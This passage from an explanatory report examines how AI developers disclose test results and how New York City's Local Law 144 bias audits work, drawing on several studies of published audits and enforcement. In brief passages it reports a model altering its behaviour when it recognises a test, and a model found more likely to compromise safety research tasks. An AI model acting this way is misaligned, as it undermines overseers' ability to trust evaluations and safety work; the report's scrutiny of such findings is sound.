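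When a developer hasn't published a test result, the remedy depends on whether it ran the test. If it didn't, it needs staff, money or a better method. If it did, a customer can ask for the result or a regulator can order its release. It can be hard to tell which applies. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and the model's first fairness results appeared a year and a half later. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had delayed the test or the publication, but many customers had already chosen the model by the time the results appeared.

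Companies sometimes disclose that they are withholding information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Outsiders therefore know that passages are missing, although they can't check them.

In other cases the company publishes a result without enough detail to judge it, such as the sample size or the pass mark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the card for Anthropic's newest model, describes a biology exercise in which no team's work scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the model to be below its danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what score would have crossed it.

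The same card also gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, Claude's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this recognition affected a choice or action in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The finding concerns safety tests, but the same effect could matter for bias tests. If a model answers more carefully whenever it recognises a well-known set of questions about stereotypes, its score will make it look fairer than it is in ordinary use.

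Readers can miss a bad result even when a company discloses it in full. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the June 2026 card for reporting declines in safety quietly under a reassuring headline. In one case, British government testers found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The September card is more direct. In its opening summary, Anthropic describes some safety results as "mixed" and says it has raised its assessment of one catastrophic risk from very low to low.

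### Whether the reasons for withholding hold up

Companies have some good reasons to keep test material private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help the next attacker, and so could a list of successful red-teaming prompts. This argument hardly applies to fairness tests, because knowing that a model writes warmer summaries for men does not help anyone carry out an attack. Even for security tests, a company can publish the number of prompts, the types of attack and the success rates without the prompts themselves.

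Legal exposure is a more serious concern. If a developer publishes results that show a difference between groups, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them in court, while a competitor that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. Reuel and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", which would protect companies that report problems in good faith. These could encourage disclosure, but they would need limits so that a company couldn't publish evidence of discrimination and then keep discriminating.

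The study's figures suggest that legal risk doesn't fully explain the lack of disclosure. Google, Anthropic and xAI are all American, yet their average scores on bias were 2.00, 1.22 and 0. Cost doesn't fully explain it either, since Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, averaged 1.83 on bias against OpenAI's 1.47. Companies in similar positions make different choices, so managers probably have more freedom to publish than these explanations imply.

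A developer could also argue that publishing a test makes it easier to game, because other companies can train their models on the questions. This is a good reason to keep some questions secret, but not to withhold the sample size, the grader, the margin of error or the result. A developer could release 50 example questions, keep the other 950 private, and let an outside tester confirm the score.

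The interviewees quoted in the study spoke about priorities, politics, embarrassment, regulation and a lack of methods or staff, but none mentioned misuse or gaming. Ten interviews are too few to show that developers who give those two reasons are insincere, but a customer can still question them. Before renting a model, the recruitment company could offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the results of any test on hiring or written summaries. A developer that still refused could no longer cite misuse or gaming as the reason, and a developer without results would have to say that it had none.

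## Laws that require bias audits and adversarial testing

Many developers publish nothing about bias when disclosure is voluntary, so some governments have begun to require tests. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by sex and race every year and publish the findings.

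### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a "simplified output, including a score, classification or recommendation", according to the text quoted by CIO Dive, a technology news site. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition if the employer does any of the following:

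- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

The CV assistant's recommendation is a simplified output, because the department's examples include advice on whether to interview someone. Its written summaries probably aren't, since the rule limits the term to predictions and classifications. If the recruitment company removed the recommendation and kept the summaries, its customers might no longer need an audit, even though recruiters would still read summaries that could favour some applicants.

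Whether the law covers the recommendation also depends on how the employer weighs it against other factors. An employer that gives it 40 per cent of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and gives experience and a skills test 30 per cent each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same assistant but gives the recommendation 30 per cent and the other two factors 35 per cent each does not. Applicants can't see the weights, and many employers may never have written any down.

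The legal duty falls on the employer, not on the recruitment company that sells the assistant or the developer of the underlying model. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. An employer will often have to ask the seller for an audit, because the seller holds the data.

### What the auditor calculates

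The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial interest in the employer or the seller during the audit. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

This measure is the same as the disparate impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also omits error rates, so it doesn't show whether the tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than those from another.

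In the department's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, but the tool assessed only 17 of them and selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

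For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss differences that matter to applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that tenth includes 14 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

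The employer must post the results on the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify applicants at least ten business days before it uses the tool and tell them how to request an alternative process if it offers one, which it isn't required to do.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but many people in the industry look for at least 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule. Under this US federal guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.70, like the CV assistant's in the invented test of 400 CVs, could publish it and keep using the tool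 under Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

### The search of 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' bias audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 had posted a notice.

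These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping an unfavourable result private. Some reports were probably hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that needed an audit, but 6 per cent if 300 did.

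The replies suggest that employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them matters a great deal. Of the 26 employers that responded, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Employers that considered themselves exempt may have been more willing to reply. Some may have been right, but neither the researchers nor applicants could check. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

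The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Even without these limitations, the main problem would remain that nobody outside the companies knows how many of them should have published an audit.

### What the published audits contain

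Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published results were below 0.8. But auditors in a related study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer removed its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

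For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of 2.3 per cent is not directly comparable, because it is the share of all ratios that were low. An audit in the department's format has 23 ratios, so if 2.3 per cent of all ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one.

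All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or a combination of race and sex, so a company that compared only men with women would have missed them.

The reported ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group:

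s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of known applicants in the group, s is the number selected, and x is the number of people whose group is unknown. In the department's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate of any racial group.

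With this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. Under either assumption, a published ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool treats people equally.

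The law allows invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, which means the audits didn't measure the tool at all. About half of every group will score above the median in such a test, so the ratios will tend towards 1.00 however the real tool behaves. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

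### Enforcement and the risk of publishing

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The audit covered the law's first two years, July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The bias-audit vendor AI Audits USA reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group.

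These accounts come from a law firm and two companies that sell audits, all of which benefit if employers worry about enforcement. The 17 instances also may not involve 17 different companies, and they were only "potential" violations. Still, two sets of officials looked at the same companies and reached very different results, which suggests that the low number of violations the city found is a poor measure of how well employers complied.

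Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. The settlement they cite was only $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year, but not publishing could still seem safer because enforcement relied on complaints and applicants seldom knew whether the law applied. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law as of their 2025 paper.

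That may change. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, so hiring tools may not be a priority.

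In April 2024, the US Department of Justice and other agencies declared in a *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights laws applied to automated systems. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 took a much narrower view of discrimination. The memo argued that enforcement based on disparate impact (unequal results without proof of intent) contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

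If federal agencies stop bringing such cases, an employer has less to fear from publishing a ratio of 0.70, but also less reason to calculate it. Outside New York City, the second effect may well be larger. A memo can't repeal a law, however, and applicants can still sue. According to Mills, the current case *Mobley v. Workday* could help settle whether sellers of hiring software, as well as employers, can face discrimination claims. If they can, the recruitment company would have a strong reason to test its assistant even though Local Law 144 places no duty on it.

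### European rules on data and advanced models

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how legislators softened the EU AI Act's data requirement for high-risk systems. An early draft required data to be representative, complete and free of errors, while the final text requires data sets that are "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors".

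Unlike New York's impact ratio, this wording doesn't give a team a number to calculate. It also concerns what goes into a system, and data that meets this standard can still lead to unfair results. A complete and accurate record of ten years of hiring would include any prejudice the recruiters had shown. The recruitment company would also have difficulty because it rents its model and can't inspect the training data.

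European rules for general-purpose models have focused more on severe harm than on unequal treatment. Raman and colleagues point out that the March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice prioritised "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the combined effect of many biased outputs. Red-teaming similarly often concentrates on cybersecurity, biological threats and harmful content. Legal pressure could therefore improve adversarial testing of advanced models without anyone checking for bias in tasks such as summarising CVs.

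### Dividing the duties between providers and deployers

It is hard to write a fairness test into law for a model that might summarise CVs, mark essays or draft poems. Raman and colleagues argue that no general requirement can make such a model fair for every use. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

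One proposal sets separate duties for providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product. A provider would deal with obvious problems, such as a data set in which every depiction of a group is offensive. It would also pay for research into how its training choices affect later uses, and disclose which companies use the model and for what. Disclosure matters because many employers may rely on the same model. If the model undervalues a certain kind of career, the same applicant could lose interviews at all of them, and no single employer's audit would reveal the pattern.

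As a deployer, the recruitment company would report how people use its assistant, whether the assistant stores information about them, and which social groups its users belong to, though it could disclose some of this only to auditors or regulators. It would also test the product. Raman and colleagues list eight kinds of evaluation, classified by when they take place, whether the data is real or artificial, and who does the testing. The examples in the last column are invented.

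| Evaluation | Stage | Data | Tester | Example for the CV assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Before release | Artificial | Internal | Compare summaries of one CV under different names |
| Bug bounty | Before release | Artificial | External | Pay outsiders who find biased summaries |
| Historical data | Before release | Real | Internal | Run last year's applications through the assistant |
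| Compliance audit | Before release | Real | External | Have an auditor calculate impact ratios |
| Simulation | After release | Artificial | Internal | Create a month of invented applications |
| Public red-teaming | After release | Artificial | External | Invite job seekers to look for failures |
| A/B test | After release | Real | Internal | Show the recommendation to only half of recruiters |
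| Incident reports | After release | Real | External | Collect applicants' complaints |

Of these examples, only the A/B test would directly measure how the recommendation changes recruiters' decisions. Local Law 144 requires only the compliance audit.

Raman and colleagues warn that collecting demographic data can expose non-citizens or gay people to surveillance, and they recommend keeping the data separate and collecting as little as possible. But the New York audits show why auditors need this data, because a ratio means little when they don't know the race of most applicants.

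The division of duties is sensible because each company would report what it is best placed to know. But it is untested, and Raman and colleagues deliberately specify procedures instead of acceptable results. New York's law also largely specifies procedures once an employer accepts that it applies, and some employers met its requirements with random numbers. Laws that require evaluations need to set minimum standards for them, even if regulators can't agree on what result is fair.

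### Better tests or more paperwork

Local Law 144 has led to some testing. At least 11 auditing firms have worked on the published reports, and outsiders can now read figures that employers would probably have kept private. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. Practitioners elsewhere say legal risk helps them get money and staff for this work.

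There is no evidence yet that the law has made hiring fairer. Even the employer that gave up its tools may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to audit them. Wright and colleagues suggest requiring employers to report results for the human alternative, so that applicants can compare it with the software.

Much of the paperwork problem comes from provisions in the law that legislators could change. Both research teams want a central public register of audits, so that applicants wouldn't have to search for them and employers couldn't replace an old report with a new one at the same web address, which Gerchick and colleagues saw happen. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. That would remove the easiest way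 to avoid an audit, though the law still wouldn't cover written summaries.

A minimum impact ratio is harder to justify. It would give the audit consequences, but Wright and colleagues accept that any limit would be arbitrary and blunt. It would also share the weaknesses of demographic parity, since a perfectly accurate tool could fail and a careless employer could pass. A low ratio would be better used to trigger an investigation, in which the employer would have to explain the difference and show how often the tool rejected qualified people from each group.

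The least expensive improvement might be to require a short declaration from every employer that uses hiring software but considers itself exempt. The declaration would name the tool and state how much weight the employer gives its output. Some employers would lie or fail to file, but the department would have a list of claims to check, and researchers could begin to estimate how many employers should have published an audit.
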